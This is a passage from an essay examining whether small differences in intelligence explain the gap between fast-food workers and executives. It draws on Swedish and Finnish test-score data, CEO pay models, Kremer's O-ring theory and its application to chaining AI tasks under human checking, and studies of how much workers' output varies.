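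At the other end, about a tenth of the 54,000, some 5,300 men, had jobs that the researchers classed as low-skilled. These men had a better set of scores at eighteen than the typical head of a large company, and there were about 36 of them for every large-company CEO. In the fast-food argument, the executive is a little more intelligent than the worker at the counter, but in thousands of cases the man in the low-skilled job had the better set of scores.

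Cognitive ability, noncognitive ability and height also explain little of CEOs' higher pay. Large-company CEOs earned about 12 times as much as comparable men outside the CEO group and the four professions. After adjusting for the three traits, Adams and colleagues found that the CEOs still earned 9.7 times as much. On the logarithmic scale used in the analysis, the traits account for a tenth of the CEOs' pay premium, compared with about a quarter of the premium for physicians, lawyers and engineers.

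Comparing brothers and adjusting for education reduces the CEOs' advantage much further, to about 2.7 times. This figure can't separate the influence of family from that of individual talent, because the same men appear in the data year after year. For a man without brothers, the method therefore removes whatever stays constant about him, including talents that no test measured, along with his family's influence.

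The Swedish data also allow a check on Hauser's conclusion about schooling. Among Swedish men in general, one extra SD of cognitive ability went with about 9.6 per cent more income. When the researchers also allowed for the level and field of education, the figure fell to 5.8 per cent. The figure for noncognitive ability fell only from 11.5 to 10.8 per cent. Schooling thus seems to account for around 40 per cent of the link between test scores and income, rather than "most" of it. Hauser's estimate may be higher because he studied occupational standing, which depends on qualifications more directly than income does.

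Among the CEOs, company size predicted pay far better than the men's traits did. Economists have tried to explain this pattern with models of executive pay.

### Whether the highest earners score highest

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the test scores and wages of about 59,000 Swedish men. Cognitive ability rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one SD above average, or an IQ of 115. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men who earned just less. The pattern for occupational prestige was similar but weaker.

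They had expected something like this, because they think family background and cumulative advantage, in which early success makes later success easier, matter more than ability for reaching the top. *You're right* (Low, 2023), a Bloomberg report, summarized the result more simply in its headline as "those who get paid the most aren't the smartest". That is fair, although an average IQ of 115 is still well above the population average.

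*On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023), a short note marked as very preliminary, repeats the analysis on very similar Finnish data and finds a different shape. Average ability keeps rising with earnings all the way to the top, and rises faster there. Below the top tenth of earners, the Finnish and Swedish curves look almost the same. Both are flat up to about the 40th percentile of earnings and then turn upwards.

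The Finnish sample is larger than the Swedish one. Terviö had test scores for 476,000 men, and his main analysis used those born between 1962 and 1974, with more than 3,000 men in each percentile of earnings. One per cent of the Swedish sample is only about 590 men. If scores within such a group have an SD of about 10 points, a difference of roughly one IQ point between neighbouring percentiles could easily be due to chance. The slight decline in the Swedish top 1 per cent might be that small, but a plateau across the whole top tenth is harder to attribute to chance.

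The nine-step scale doesn't look like the cause either. It groups together everyone above an IQ of about 126, which could hide differences among very able men, but the curve kept its shape when Terviö calculated finer scores. He weighted those scores to predict earnings as well as possible, which might have exaggerated the relationship, but the nine-step scores and the three separate subtests show the same upward curve. Scores on the Finnish scale also rose from one generation to the next while the boundaries between steps stayed fixed, so a growing share of men reached the top step. This makes it somewhat less impressive that 29 per cent of the highest-earning men were on that step.

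The income data differ more seriously. Finland's statistical office had top-coded the wages, replacing every wage in the top 1 per cent in a given year with the median of that 1 per cent. Terviö points out that this should flatten the curve near the top, so it can't easily explain why his curve is steeper. But the cap could also steepen the curve if steady high earners score better than men who had one lucky year, a possibility he doesn't test. He ranked men by their average earnings between the ages of 35 and 45. With capped wages, a man reaches the top by being well paid every year, whereas without a cap, a single year of very high pay can put him there.

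Terviö suggests some other possible causes. Business owners can sometimes take their income as capital gains, and the two countries may draw the line between earnings and capital income differently. Swedish men also took the test before military service, while Finns took it in the first weeks of service. If some able young Swedes didn't try very hard and later became rich, they would lower the average score at the top. He finds none of these explanations conclusive and calls the difference a mystery.

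Other evidence from Sweden makes the plateau harder to interpret. When Adams and colleagues grouped their 26,000 CEOs by company size, the groups' average traits rose almost in a straight line with their average pay. They also divided the highest cognitive scores into groups of about 1 per cent of the population each, and pay kept rising with ability across those groups. Both results concern only CEOs. In the wider population, the plateau could partly reflect a changing mix of jobs. Swedish finance professionals earned more than doctors but scored about nine points lower, so a pay bracket with more finance professionals and fewer doctors would have a lower average score even if ability raised pay within both professions. But Finland has both professions too, so the mix of jobs alone doesn't explain why its curve is different.

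Ability could still raise earnings at the top even if average scores plateau among the highest earners. Keuschnigg and colleagues look at the ability of men at each income level, whereas an employer or an investor would want to know how ability affects income. Suppose ability raises everybody's pay, but a few men in every thousand make a fortune by chance. Those men would take most of the places at the very top and lower the average score there, even though each extra IQ point still raised pay. Terviö instead compared earnings across ability levels and found that they rose throughout the range.

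The Finnish and Swedish results also differ much less on the average ability of top earners than on the shape of the curve relating ability to income. The top 1 per cent of Finnish earners average around the 80th percentile in cognitive ability, or an IQ of about 113 to 115. Swedish top earners and the heads of large Swedish companies score about the same. So whichever curve is right, people at the top of the income distribution average about one SD above the mean.

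In both countries, men in the lower half of the earnings distribution scored close to the population average, except in the lowest few percentiles. The gap between the best-paid and the low-paid was therefore about 15 points, much smaller than the 27 points between British physical scientists and packers. Low earnings are a poor guide to low-paid work, however, since some men earned little because they were ill, abroad or out of work for much of the year. The armed forces had also tested only 69 per cent of the Finns in the bottom tenth of earners, against more than 85 per cent in the top tenth, and the missing men may well have had lower scores.

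### Two opposite conclusions about machines

People can easily use these results to support the fast-food argument. Executives are fairly ordinary, with IQs of about 114, and many low-paid workers score as high. By that reasoning, a machine with ordinary intelligence should be close to running a company.

Test scores explain very little of who becomes a CEO or what CEOs earn. One could just as easily use these findings to argue the opposite, that executives' success depends mostly on something else and that giving a machine more intelligence would do little to make it a better executive.

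The first conclusion mistakes the average score of executives for the score that the job requires. Swedish men who ran a company founded by an older relative had an average IQ of about 105, and they scored about four points lower than the heads of non-family firms of the same size. Connections and an early start may have helped them. A high score doesn't guarantee the job either, since more than 60,000 men had better traits than the median large-company CEO but never became one during the seven years that Adams and colleagues observed.

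When very few people are selected for a quality only loosely related to a test, their average score should also be moderate. Suppose a single quality, distributed on a bell curve, had decided which 148 of the 1.27 million men would run the largest companies. Those men would all be more than 3.7 SDs above the mean in that quality, and would average about 3.9. If the quality were cognitive ability itself, their average IQ would be almost 160. Their actual average was about one SD above the mean, which would fit a correlation of roughly 0.27 between the test and the deciding quality. In real life that quality would include luck and family, so it would not be pure talent. The example shows only that an average IQ of 116 is compatible with a job that calls for something extremely rare.

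Job ratings give a very different impression from the test scores of the people who hold those jobs. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics rates the job of chief executive 99 out of 100 for critical and analytical thinking, and 100 for leadership and for problem solving and decision making. These ratings describe how heavily the job relies on a skill, which a person can learn over decades without having been among the top test scorers in youth.

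The Swedish men took their test at eighteen, when none of them could have run a large company. Before they got that job, most went to university, and they spent years at work learning an industry and getting to know the people in it. A machine that matches their scores has therefore matched them only as conscripts. How long it would take to acquire the rest is a question of development distance, which can't be determined from those scores.

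The second conclusion, that a machine would gain little from more intelligence, has a different flaw. Companies choose CEOs for several qualities, which hides the value of each quality when we compare only the people chosen. Suppose two independent qualities, cognitive ability and leadership, contribute equally to running a company, and a board accepts anyone whose two scores add up to at least four SDs above average. Someone with one SD of cognitive ability and three of leadership would just meet this standard, and would do the job as well as someone with the reverse. A researcher who studied only people who just meet the standard would find no connection between test scores and performance, even though each extra SD of cognitive ability would have made any of them better at the job.

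A similar effect may explain the weakest results in the Swedish study. Adams and colleagues followed 1,683 executives who moved between companies, to see whether each kept a recognisable management style, such as a liking for debt or acquisitions. Individual CEOs seemed to make a difference, but the three traits explained only 2 or 3 per cent of the variation in style and performance. Companies with more able executives had slightly lower operating returns. The researchers suggest that companies in trouble may look for abler people, in which case the low returns came before the appointments.

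The pay of Swedish CEOs rose steadily with cognitive ability up to the highest group, by about 13 per cent for each SD without adjusting for company size. It showed no sign of diminishing returns within the human range. But the data provide little evidence about intelligence beyond that range, so it would be reckless to extrapolate the trend to a machine ten SDs above the average person.

The second conclusion does contain a sound warning. Noncognitive ability counted for almost twice as much as cognitive ability in the selection of CEOs, and a machine that scores well on reasoning problems may have nothing corresponding to it. The machine may also lack abilities that practically every conscript had, such as remembering what he had agreed to the week before. These abilities don't affect the Swedish comparison or add to an IQ score, but a machine without them would fail at the executive's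 job, and quite possibly at the fast-food worker's too, even with a high score.

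## Economic models: how small differences in ability become large differences in pay

The heads of large Swedish companies scored only about one SD above average at eighteen, and their measured traits accounted for a tenth of their pay premium. Economists have modeled how a market could pay such people many times more than others even if they were barely better at the job. These models are the best support for the third step of the fast-food argument, that a small difference in intelligence produces very different roles. But "ability" in these models is not a test score, and most of the models do not compare fast-food workers with executives.

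### One performer, many buyers

The American economist Sherwin Rosen described the basic mechanism in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981). It works when buyers prefer one good performance to several mediocre ones and one performer can serve many buyers at little extra cost.

Suppose listeners will pay $11 to hear one singer and $10 to hear another. If each fills a 500-seat hall, the better singer earns $5,500 a night and the other $5,000, so a 10 per cent difference in quality produces a 10 per cent difference in income. Now suppose both can sell recordings to the same million listeners, each listener wants only one recording, and copies cost almost nothing to make. Even if the weaker singer cuts the price to a few cents, the better one can charge nearly a dollar more and still sell to everybody. The same difference in quality now earns the better singer about $1 million and leaves the other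 with almost nothing. Real listeners have different tastes, so the weaker singer would usually keep some of them.

Nobody has a scale of talent with real units, so talent can't be compared directly with income. Koenig (2021), in *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, instead studied what happened to entertainers' incomes when their audiences suddenly grew. Before television, successful American entertainers typically played to a few hundred people. The first television stations filmed mostly live and close to their antennas, so a new station gave local actors, musicians and dancers an audience roughly ten times as large.

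Koenig compared 722 local labour markets using census records from 1940 to 1970. A local television station roughly doubled the share of entertainers who were among the top 1 per cent of American earners, from about 4 per cent to 8. Between the 95th and 99th percentiles of earners, the increase was half as large and might have been due to chance. Fewer entertainers had middling pay and more had low pay. In places that could receive a television signal, the number of jobs for entertainers fell by about 13 per cent, though this estimate has a wide margin of error.

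An accident of regulation makes it possible to check whether places that got a station were booming anyway. In 1948 officials found a mistake in their model of how signals interfere and stopped licensing new stations for four years, so some places that were next in line had to wait. There was no such rise in top incomes among entertainers in those places, or among doctors, engineers and managers in the places with stations. After the videotape recorder arrived in 1956, stations could show programmes filmed elsewhere, and the local advantage disappeared. Korla Pandit, an organist who had been a favourite on Los Angeles television, failed to win a national audience. By the 1960s he was reportedly teaching piano and playing at mall openings, though there is no reason to think he had become a worse organist.

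This is good evidence that a larger market raises pay at the very top and lowers it in the middle. It doesn't show that the stars were only slightly better than the rest, because Koenig had no measure of talent. About 60 per cent of the future television stars he traced in the 1940 census were already in the top tenth of earners, so television seems mostly to have raised the pay of people who already earned a lot.

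### Matching managers to companies

A chief executive's good decisions affect the whole company, so the company's size plays much the same role as the size of a singer's audience, even though an executive can't be copied like a recording. *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (Gabaix and Landier, 2008) turns this idea into a formula for pay, using an assignment model in which competition matches more able people to larger companies.

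Let *S* be the value of a company, *T* the talent of its manager, and *C* a constant that converts talent into a fraction of the company's value. The manager then adds

value added = *S* × *C* × *T*

Suppose one manager would add 0.2 per cent to the value of any company and another would add 0.1 per cent. At a company worth $10 billion, the better manager would add $20 million and the other $10 million. At a company worth $1 billion, they would add $2 million and $1 million. Hiring the better manager is therefore worth an extra $10 million to the larger company but only $1 million to the smaller one, so the larger company will outbid the smaller. The same competition throughout the market puts the best manager in the largest company, the next best in the next largest, and so on.

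Pay then builds up in steps. At each rank *n*, a company will pay for a slightly better manager exactly what the improvement is worth to it:

pay step at rank *n* = *C* × *S*(*n*) × (talent step at rank *n*)

To add up the steps, we need to know how company sizes and talent change with rank. Company sizes roughly follow Zipf's law, which means that the second-largest company is worth half as much as the largest, and the tenth-largest a tenth as much. If the largest is worth *A*, then

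*S*(*n*) = *A* / *n*

Nobody has a similar list of managers' talents. Gabaix and Landier instead used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the far ends of distributions. For almost any distribution that economists use, the steps in talent near the top follow a simple power of rank. They settled on

talent step at rank *n* = *B* × *n*^(−1/3)

where *B* is another constant. The step near rank 1 is therefore about twice as large as the step near rank 8. Multiplying by company size gives

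pay step at rank *n* = *ABC* × *n*^(−4/3)

A manager's pay is the sum of all the steps below, plus the pay of the least able manager in the market, which is negligible for people near the top. The sum comes to

pay at rank *n* = 3*ABC* × *n*^(−1/3)

Finally, *n* equals *A*/*S*, so company size can replace rank. The value *A* is 250 times the value of the 250th-largest company, which Gabaix and Landier used as their reference firm. With all the constants collected into *D*, the result is

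pay = *D* × (reference firm size)^(2/3) × (own firm size)^(1/3)

In any one year, a company eight times as large as another pays its CEO twice as much. But if every company becomes eight times as large, CEO pay also rises eightfold, because each company's rivals can now bid more for the same people.

Gabaix and Landier got the cube root by choosing the exponent for the talent steps to fit existing evidence. Economists had known since the 1950s that CEO pay rises much more slowly than company size. The other exponent, two thirds, follows from the assumption that a manager's effect is proportional to company size, so it could have failed to fit the data. Among the thousand largest American companies from 1992 to 2004, Gabaix and Landier estimated exponents of 0.37 for a company's own size and 0.72 for the reference firm's. Across 17 countries, however, the second exponent was only 0.38, although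 the international data were poor.

### What the 0.016 per cent compares

If Zipf's law holds exactly, the largest company is worth 250 times as much as the 250th. The cube root of 250 is 6.3, so its CEO earns 6.3 times as much as the CEO of the 250th. Median pay among the 500 best-paid American CEOs in 2004 was $8.3 million, so the CEO of the largest company would earn about $53 million. Yet by Gabaix and Landier's calculation, moving that CEO to company number 250 for a year would raise that company's value by only 0.016 per cent. The company was worth $25 billion, so it would gain about $4 million but pay its CEO about $44 million more. At a company 250 times as large, the same 0.016 per cent would be worth about $1 billion.

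Zipf's law overstates the size of the largest company here. A company 250 times as large as company 250 would have been worth more than $6 trillion, far more than any company was worth in 2004. For a company worth $1 trillion, the formula gives the CEO 3.4 times the pay of the CEO at company 250, which is still a large difference in pay for such a small difference in talent.

A simpler argument reaches a similar conclusion. Suppose a better CEO would cost company 250 an extra $25 million, or 0.1 per cent of its value, and the company chooses not to hire one. If the better CEO would have raised the company's value by more than that, it should have made the offer. So the better CEO must be worth at most an extra 0.1 per cent. This reasoning doesn't depend on Zipf's law or any assumption about how talent varies, but it does assume that the company knows what the better CEO would be worth.

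The 0.016 per cent figure comes from comparing the best CEO with the 250th best, both from the extreme top of a population of millions. It doesn't measure the difference in ability between people in general, though someone defending the fast-food argument might use it that way. With Gabaix and Landier's values, the same formula implies that a company would lose about 4 per cent of its value if the millionth-best manager ran it instead of the best, and about 90 per cent if the 100-millionth did. The formula was never meant for people that far down the ranking, so the 90 per cent estimate is unreliable, and the 0.016 per cent can't be extended to them either.

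Gabaix and Landier also cite studies that found companies do worse when a founder's child takes over than when the owners choose a CEO competitively. That fits the idea that it may matter little which of several hundred leading candidates a board picks, but much more whether it picks one of them at all.

Nobody can convert the 0.016 per cent into IQ points either. "Talent" in the model means an effect on company value. A large company already has products, staff, factories and customers, so even a brilliant new CEO may not be able to change much in a year. A large difference in ability between two CEOs could therefore have a tiny effect. The model's exponents also imply a ceiling on talent, with the best managers clustered just below it, whereas the bell curve used for IQ has no ceiling. Gabaix and Landier could infer only the market's estimate of each CEO's talent from pay, and they write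 that the spread of true talent is surely greater.

### Starbucks

Investors sometimes value a CEO far more highly. In August 2024, Starbucks announced that it had hired Brian Niccol, then head of the restaurant chain Chipotle. Starbucks shares rose by almost a quarter in a day, adding roughly $20 billion to the company's value. A gain of 0.016 per cent would have been about $14 million, less than a thousandth of that.

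Some of the discrepancy arises because the comparisons differ. Gabaix and Landier compare two highly ranked CEOs for one year, while investors in Starbucks were comparing Niccol, over however many years they expected him to stay, with a predecessor under whom the company had been struggling. But even ten years at 0.016 per cent would come to only 0.16 per cent. Relief at the predecessor's departure may account for much of the rest, but it does not explain why shares in Chipotle, the company Niccol was leaving, fell by about 7.5 per cent on the same day.

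A better explanation may be that the model ranks all managers on a single scale. Niccol had turned round a restaurant chain, and his experience might have been worth billions to Starbucks but very little to a bank or an oil company. In that case, Starbucks only had to beat his next-best offer, rather than pay him what he was worth to the company. When fit matters this much, pay is a poor measure of a person's value to a company, and the argument about the extra $25 million no longer puts a limit on that value.

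Investors may also have been wrong, since a share price on the day of an announcement is only a forecast. People remember this appointment because the reaction was so extreme, so it is a poor guide to the average appointment. But it does show that informed people with money at stake can believe that replacing one executive is worth far more than a fraction of a per cent. If they are right, a machine nearly as good as the average executive might still be much worse than the right executive for the job.

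### Bargaining power and luck

All of this assumes that companies pay CEOs what competition requires. The American law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried are the best-known defenders of a different view, that CEOs have power over the boards that set their pay and take as much as they can without provoking outrage. On this view, stock options helped CEOs do so because they looked like an incentive and made the size of the payment harder to see. If Bebchuk and Fried are right, one CEO may earn more than another because of greater power over the board, and it is a mistake to infer greater talent from the higher pay.

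Gabaix and Landier reply that the pay of American CEOs and the market value of large companies both rose about sixfold between 1980 and 2003. They find it implausible that bargaining power explains the whole rise in pay, because the average CEO would then be taking about 80 per cent of their pay without justification. They also found that a deterioration of two SDs in a standard index of shareholder protection went with only 11.4 per cent more pay.

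That test is weaker than it looks. In Gabaix and Landier's own model, if a tenth of companies pay their CEOs twice as much as similar companies do, competition forces the others to respond, and the pay of all CEOs roughly doubles. Well-governed companies would then pay inflated salaries too, so comparing them with badly governed ones would show only a small difference, even if bad governance had caused the whole increase. Gabaix and Landier acknowledge that such contagion could be an alternative source of the rise.

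Gabaix and Landier concede that their competitive model doesn't fit the years from 1936 to 1970 without amendment, because executive pay in America hardly changed although companies grew. They suggest that unions and social norms may have held pay down, that more people may have acquired the skills of a CEO, or that companies then promoted from within and rarely bid for each other's managers. There is also no sign that CEO pay in Japan kept up with the enormous rise in company values in the 1980s. How much a given difference in talent raises pay therefore seems to depend on institutions as well as on company size.

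Luck is the other rival explanation. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, in *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?* (2001), found that the pay of oil-company CEOs rose with the price of oil, which no CEO controls. The competitive model can explain this, because a higher oil price makes oil companies more valuable, so they can bid more for managers. But Bertrand and Mullainathan also found that CEOs got less of this lucky pay at companies where a large shareholder could monitor them, which is harder to explain with that model.

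Luck can also affect pay in the competitive model. Boards have to estimate talent from a manager's record, and some managers have good records because their division happened to be in a growing market. When the real differences among the top candidates are as small as 0.016 per cent, chance could easily put a slightly less able manager first. The market would then turn a difference in reputation into a large difference in pay, just as it would with a difference in talent. So even if the competitive account of CEO pay is broadly right, the highest-paid manager may not be the most able.

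### Many steps, any of which can fail

Most people don't run companies, and their mistakes affect only the work they and their colleagues do. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) showed that small differences in reliability can still become large differences in pay. The name refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because its O-ring seals failed in cold weather.

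In Kremer's model, making a product takes *n* tasks. A worker's skill, *q*, is the share of the product's value that one can expect to survive the worker's task. A *q* of 0.95 might mean that the worker does the job perfectly 95 per cent of the time and ruins the product the other 5 per cent. Leaving out machinery and other capital, output is

output = *n* × *B* × (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ)

where *B* is the output per task when everyone does their job perfectly. (This *B* has nothing to do with the one in the formula for talent.) Because the skills multiply, a single bad worker can waste everybody else's effort, and a restaurant can't replace one good chef with two mediocre ones.

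Suppose a process has 100 steps, all of which must succeed. If workers complete each step correctly 99 per cent of the time, the whole process succeeds 37 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent, it succeeds only 0.6 per cent of the time. A difference of four percentage points on each step therefore produces about a sixtyfold difference in output.

Those four points can look like a small or a large difference, depending on how one describes them. The less reliable worker succeeds nearly as often but makes five times as many mistakes. The number of steps also depends on description. Kremer notes that a waiter can be described as doing one task with a reliability of 0.97, or three tasks (taking the order, serving the food, collecting the money) with a reliability of about 0.99 each. A job becomes riskier when there are more chances to spoil the product, not when it is divided into smaller tasks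 on paper.

The model also explains why workers of similar skill end up together. Suppose a product requires two tasks, and four workers have reliabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5. If the two good workers team up and the two bad ones do the same, the teams succeed 81 and 25 per cent of the time, for an expected total of 1.06 products. Two mixed teams would each succeed 45 per cent of the time, for an expected total of 0.9. A good worker is worth most to a company that already has good workers, so that company makes the highest offer. Kremer notes that McDonald's does not hire famous chefs, and Maxim's, a grand Paris restaurant, does not hire teenage waiters. Differences in pay widen further because companies with reliable workers take on more complicated products and invest in more equipment, which is less likely to be wasted by mistakes.

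Kremer's model is closer to the fast-food worker's situation than the CEO model is. It explains how two people with slightly different error rates could end up in very different companies at very different wages. But Kremer didn't measure anyone's error rate. He showed that his model fits known facts, such as secretaries at investment banks earning more than those at local banks, and he accepted that each fact could have other causes. For example, an investment bank might share its profits with its staff.

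Most workplaces also look for mistakes before the last step. In another version of the model, workers inspect the product between stages and discard it if they find one. Kremer's example is Rembrandt, whose assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure before he did the face and hands. The most reliable worker goes last, because a mistake at that stage ruins all the earlier work. This gives a company reason to pay a lot for reliability in the people who make its most expensive decisions, even if those decisions are no harder than other people's.

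### A machine that is slightly less reliable than a person

A machine that does each step nearly as well as a person may therefore do the whole job much worse. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, aleximas applies Kremer's model to automation and points out that following most of the steps in a recipe isn't enough. Whether this makes the machine unusable depends on how easily someone can catch its mistakes and have it try again.

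Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, built a model around that question. In their model, an AI system carries out a run of consecutive steps, which they call a chain, and a person checks only the final result. If the result is wrong, the AI starts the chain again. The person's expected time is

expected time = time for one check / (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ)

where each *q* is now the AI's chance of getting a step right. Suppose a chain has 100 steps and a check takes ten minutes. An AI that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time needs 2.7 attempts on average, so checking takes about 27 minutes. One that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time needs 169 attempts, and checking takes 28 hours.

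A sensible company would use the weaker AI differently. It could divide the work into five chains of 20 steps and check the result of each, which would take about 14 checks in all, or two hours and twenty minutes. The weaker AI would then take about five times as long as the stronger one, instead of sixty times. If a person could do the whole job unaided in two hours, the company would still have no use for the AI that is right 95 per cent of the time, while the one that is right 99 per cent of the time would save over an hour and a half.

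These figures assume that mistakes are independent, that the person always spots them, and that checking a long chain takes no longer than checking a short one. Demirer and colleagues make similar simplifications, though they note that a small extra cost for each step in the chain wouldn't change the main result.

In the same model, an AI can be far less reliable than a person at a step and still be worth using there. Demirer and colleagues give an example with three steps in a row. A person needs 25, 6 and 8 minutes for them (the unit of time is arbitrary), and the AI succeeds 95, 30 and 90 per cent of the time. Judged separately, only the last step is worth giving to the AI, and the work takes 35.4 minutes. If the AI does all three and a person spends four minutes checking each attempt at the end, the expected time falls to 15.6 minutes. Although the AI usually fails at the middle step,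 giving that step to a person would prevent the AI from doing all three in a row with only a final check.

This works only if a failed attempt does no harm. An analyst can discard a bad draft and ask for another, but a cook can't take back a meal that has made a customer ill, and a company can't easily undo a merger. Kremer's multiplication applies in full to such work, so a machine slightly less reliable than the person it replaces could be much less valuable. Fast-food and executive work both include some tasks that allow second attempts and some that don't, so an employer can't tell from a machine's overall success rate which of the two jobs it can take over.

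The order of the tasks matters too. In another of their examples, two steps that suit the AI alternate with two that don't, and the company is better off using no AI at all. If the two suitable steps are next to each other, the company can chain them and give both to the AI. To test whether real work follows this pattern, Demirer and colleagues combined records of how people use Anthropic's AI models with lists of the tasks in each occupation. The steps people gave to AI came in unbroken runs far more often than expected by chance. Among similar steps, those whose neighbours went to AI were more likely to go to AI themselves. A language model supplied the order of the tasks for many occupations, but the pattern also appeared in business processes that practitioners had put in order themselves. The data don't measure how often the AI fails.

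A company's use of AI can therefore change suddenly while the AI improves gradually, because better reliability may make little difference for a long time and then make a much longer chain worthwhile. An outside observer might mistake this for a jump in the AI's ability from a junior worker's level to a senior one's. The model takes the AI's reliability as given, so it doesn't predict how long engineers would need to raise it from 95 to 99 per cent, which means removing four out of every five mistakes.

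Automating part of a job might not push people out of it either. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, also assume that a product's quality comes from multiplying together how well each task is done, but they let workers move their time from automated tasks to the ones that remain. Workers can then do those tasks more carefully, and doing them well is worth more when the machine does its own tasks well. Their income can therefore rise as machines take over part of their job. If an executive's job works like this, a machine that could do nearly all of it might make the executive more expensive to hire.

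## Measured output and controlled experiments: how far workers differ at the same task

Kremer's model assumes that workers differ in reliability, and Gabaix and Landier infer managers' talent from their pay. Industrial psychologists have measured output directly by counting sales, patients treated or finished pieces of work among workers in the same job. Comparing them keeps the kind of work roughly constant, so more of the difference in output comes from the workers themselves.

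### Simple and complex jobs

The best-known summary of these counts is *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity*, by Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990). They grouped jobs by how much information a worker has to process and expressed the SD of output as a percentage of average output. The SD was about 19 per cent in simple jobs, 32 per cent in moderately complex jobs and 48 per cent in complex jobs, and considerably higher in sales.

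They corrected for two effects. A clerk's weekly output depends partly on what work comes in, which makes workers look more different than they are. Employers have also already turned away or dismissed some of the weakest people, so those who remain look more alike than the people who might do the job.

The ratios in this table follow from the three percentages. The last column assumes a log-normal curve, in which most people are bunched below the average and a long tail extends above it. The same curve is bell-shaped when plotted on a logarithmic scale.

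| Job | SD of output | One SD above average against one SD below | Top tenth against bottom tenth, bell curve | Top tenth against bottom tenth, log-normal curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 19% | 1.5 times | 2.0 times | 1.9 times |
| Middling | 32% | 1.9 times | 3.6 times | 3.0 times |
| Complex | 48% | 2.8 times | 12 times | 5 times |

The choice of curve hardly matters for simple jobs, but it matters a great deal for complex ones, because the bell curve puts the bottom tenth's output so close to zero that a small change in the SD greatly changes the ratio. *How good are the best?* (2012), an article from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports a ratio of eight for complex jobs, using an SD of 45 per cent. With an SD of 48 per cent, the same calculation gives twelve.

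Output can't follow a bell curve exactly, because with an SD of 48 per cent about one worker in fifty would produce less than nothing. In life-insurance sales, where 80,000 Hours gives an SD of 110 per cent, nearly a fifth of agents would. (A bad employee can do net harm, by using up a supervisor's time or spoiling everyone's mood, but counts of policies sold don't record that.) Hunter and his co-authors also thought negative output unlikely and suggested that the distribution stops near zero. A fivefold gap between the top and bottom tenths in a complex job is therefore more believable than a twelvefold one.

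The counts also ignore the value of the work. A doctor who cures a hundred sore throats gets the same count as one who cures a hundred cancers. Workers could differ more in the value of what they produce than in the amount, particularly in complex jobs.

Simple jobs may also leave workers less room to differ. Even a fast cook can't serve more burgers than customers order, and the fryer takes the same time for everyone.

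Each of these percentages is a share of the average for one job, so they can't be used to compare a cook with an executive. But they do affect the last step of the fast-food argument, because people who are "able to do the job" differ less in output at the counter than in complex work. A machine that had just caught up with the bottom tenth of cooks would need to double its output to match the top tenth, while in a complex job it would need to multiply its output by about five.

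### Scientists and programmers

William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, published a study of research laboratories in 1957. According to AI Impacts, he found that the top researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. Publications and patents both followed a log-normal curve.

An ecologist's essay, *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, sets out the explanation he favoured among several that Shockley offered. To publish a paper, a researcher has to find a good problem, work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, know when to stop, write it up adequately, learn from criticism, submit the paper and persist with the revisions. If *p*₁ is the chance of clearing the first of these hurdles, *p*₂ the second, and so on, then

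rate of publishing ∝ *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₈

This is the multiplication in Kremer's model, applied to one person's work instead of a team's. Someone who is 50 per cent better than a colleague at all eight would publish nearly 26 times as much. Being a third better at each is enough for a tenfold difference.

The result depends on whether the eight skills go together, though, because few people are better than a colleague at everything. Suppose that being one SD better at a skill raises the chance of clearing its hurdle by 22 per cent. If the skills are unrelated, a researcher one SD above average in overall output publishes about three times as much as one who is one SD below. If the same people are good at all eight, the ratio is more than twenty-four to one. The true ratio is presumably somewhere between, because several of the hurdles call for a general ability to reason, but persistence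 and a thick skin are noncognitive, and someone can reason well without having them, or have them without reasoning well.

Readers of the essay pointed out that researchers don't have to clear every hurdle alone. A poor writer can work with a good one. Collaboration helps the poor writer, but it could also widen the gaps in output, since a sociable researcher with a few strong skills might co-author a great many papers.

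The evidence for programmers is worse. AI Impacts says that they "purportedly" differ by a factor of ten and that this is debated, while *How much does performance differ between people?*, a research review, states that some software engineers have ten times the output of others. These claims are hard to assess without knowing which programmers they compare. If programmers' output followed a log-normal curve and varied only as much as output in Hunter and colleagues' complex jobs, the best in a team of twelve would typically produce four or five times as much as the worst. Among a hundred programmers, the best would produce about ten times as much as the worst, but only three times as much as the median programmer. So a large company could easily have a tenfold gap between its best and worst programmers without anyone being ten times as good as an ordinary colleague.

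### Very skewed output

O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, argued that individual performance is even more uneven than this. They collected 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, and compared how well two curves fitted each sample. One was the bell curve. The other was a power law, in which the number of people who produce more than *x* is

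number of people above *x* ∝ 1 / *x*^*a*

If *a* is 1.5, each time the output doubles, the number of people who reach it falls to about 35 per cent of what it was. That proportion is the same at every level, so there are far more extreme performers than on a bell curve. When *a* is 2 or less, the variance is infinite, so in practice the SD tends to keep growing as researchers add more people. It would then make no sense to say that output in a job has an SD of 48 per cent.

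The power law fit the data far better than the bell curve. Among 490,185 researchers in 54 fields, its average misfit score was 23,888, compared with more than 44 trillion for the bell curve.

That is very strong evidence against the bell curve but much weaker evidence for the power law, because O'Boyle and Aguinis compared only those two. Under a bell curve, a researcher with dozens of papers is practically impossible, so a few such people are enough to produce a score in the trillions. They did not test the log-normal curve, which also allows for such people and which Shockley had found fitted researchers well.

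The sample of researchers would also have looked skewed almost regardless of how talent is distributed. It includes only people who published at least one article in one of the top five journals in their field within nine and a half years, so everyone who tried and failed is missing. Researchers in the sample average about 1.9 publications and none can have fewer than one, so most are at or near the minimum and the rest can only be above it.

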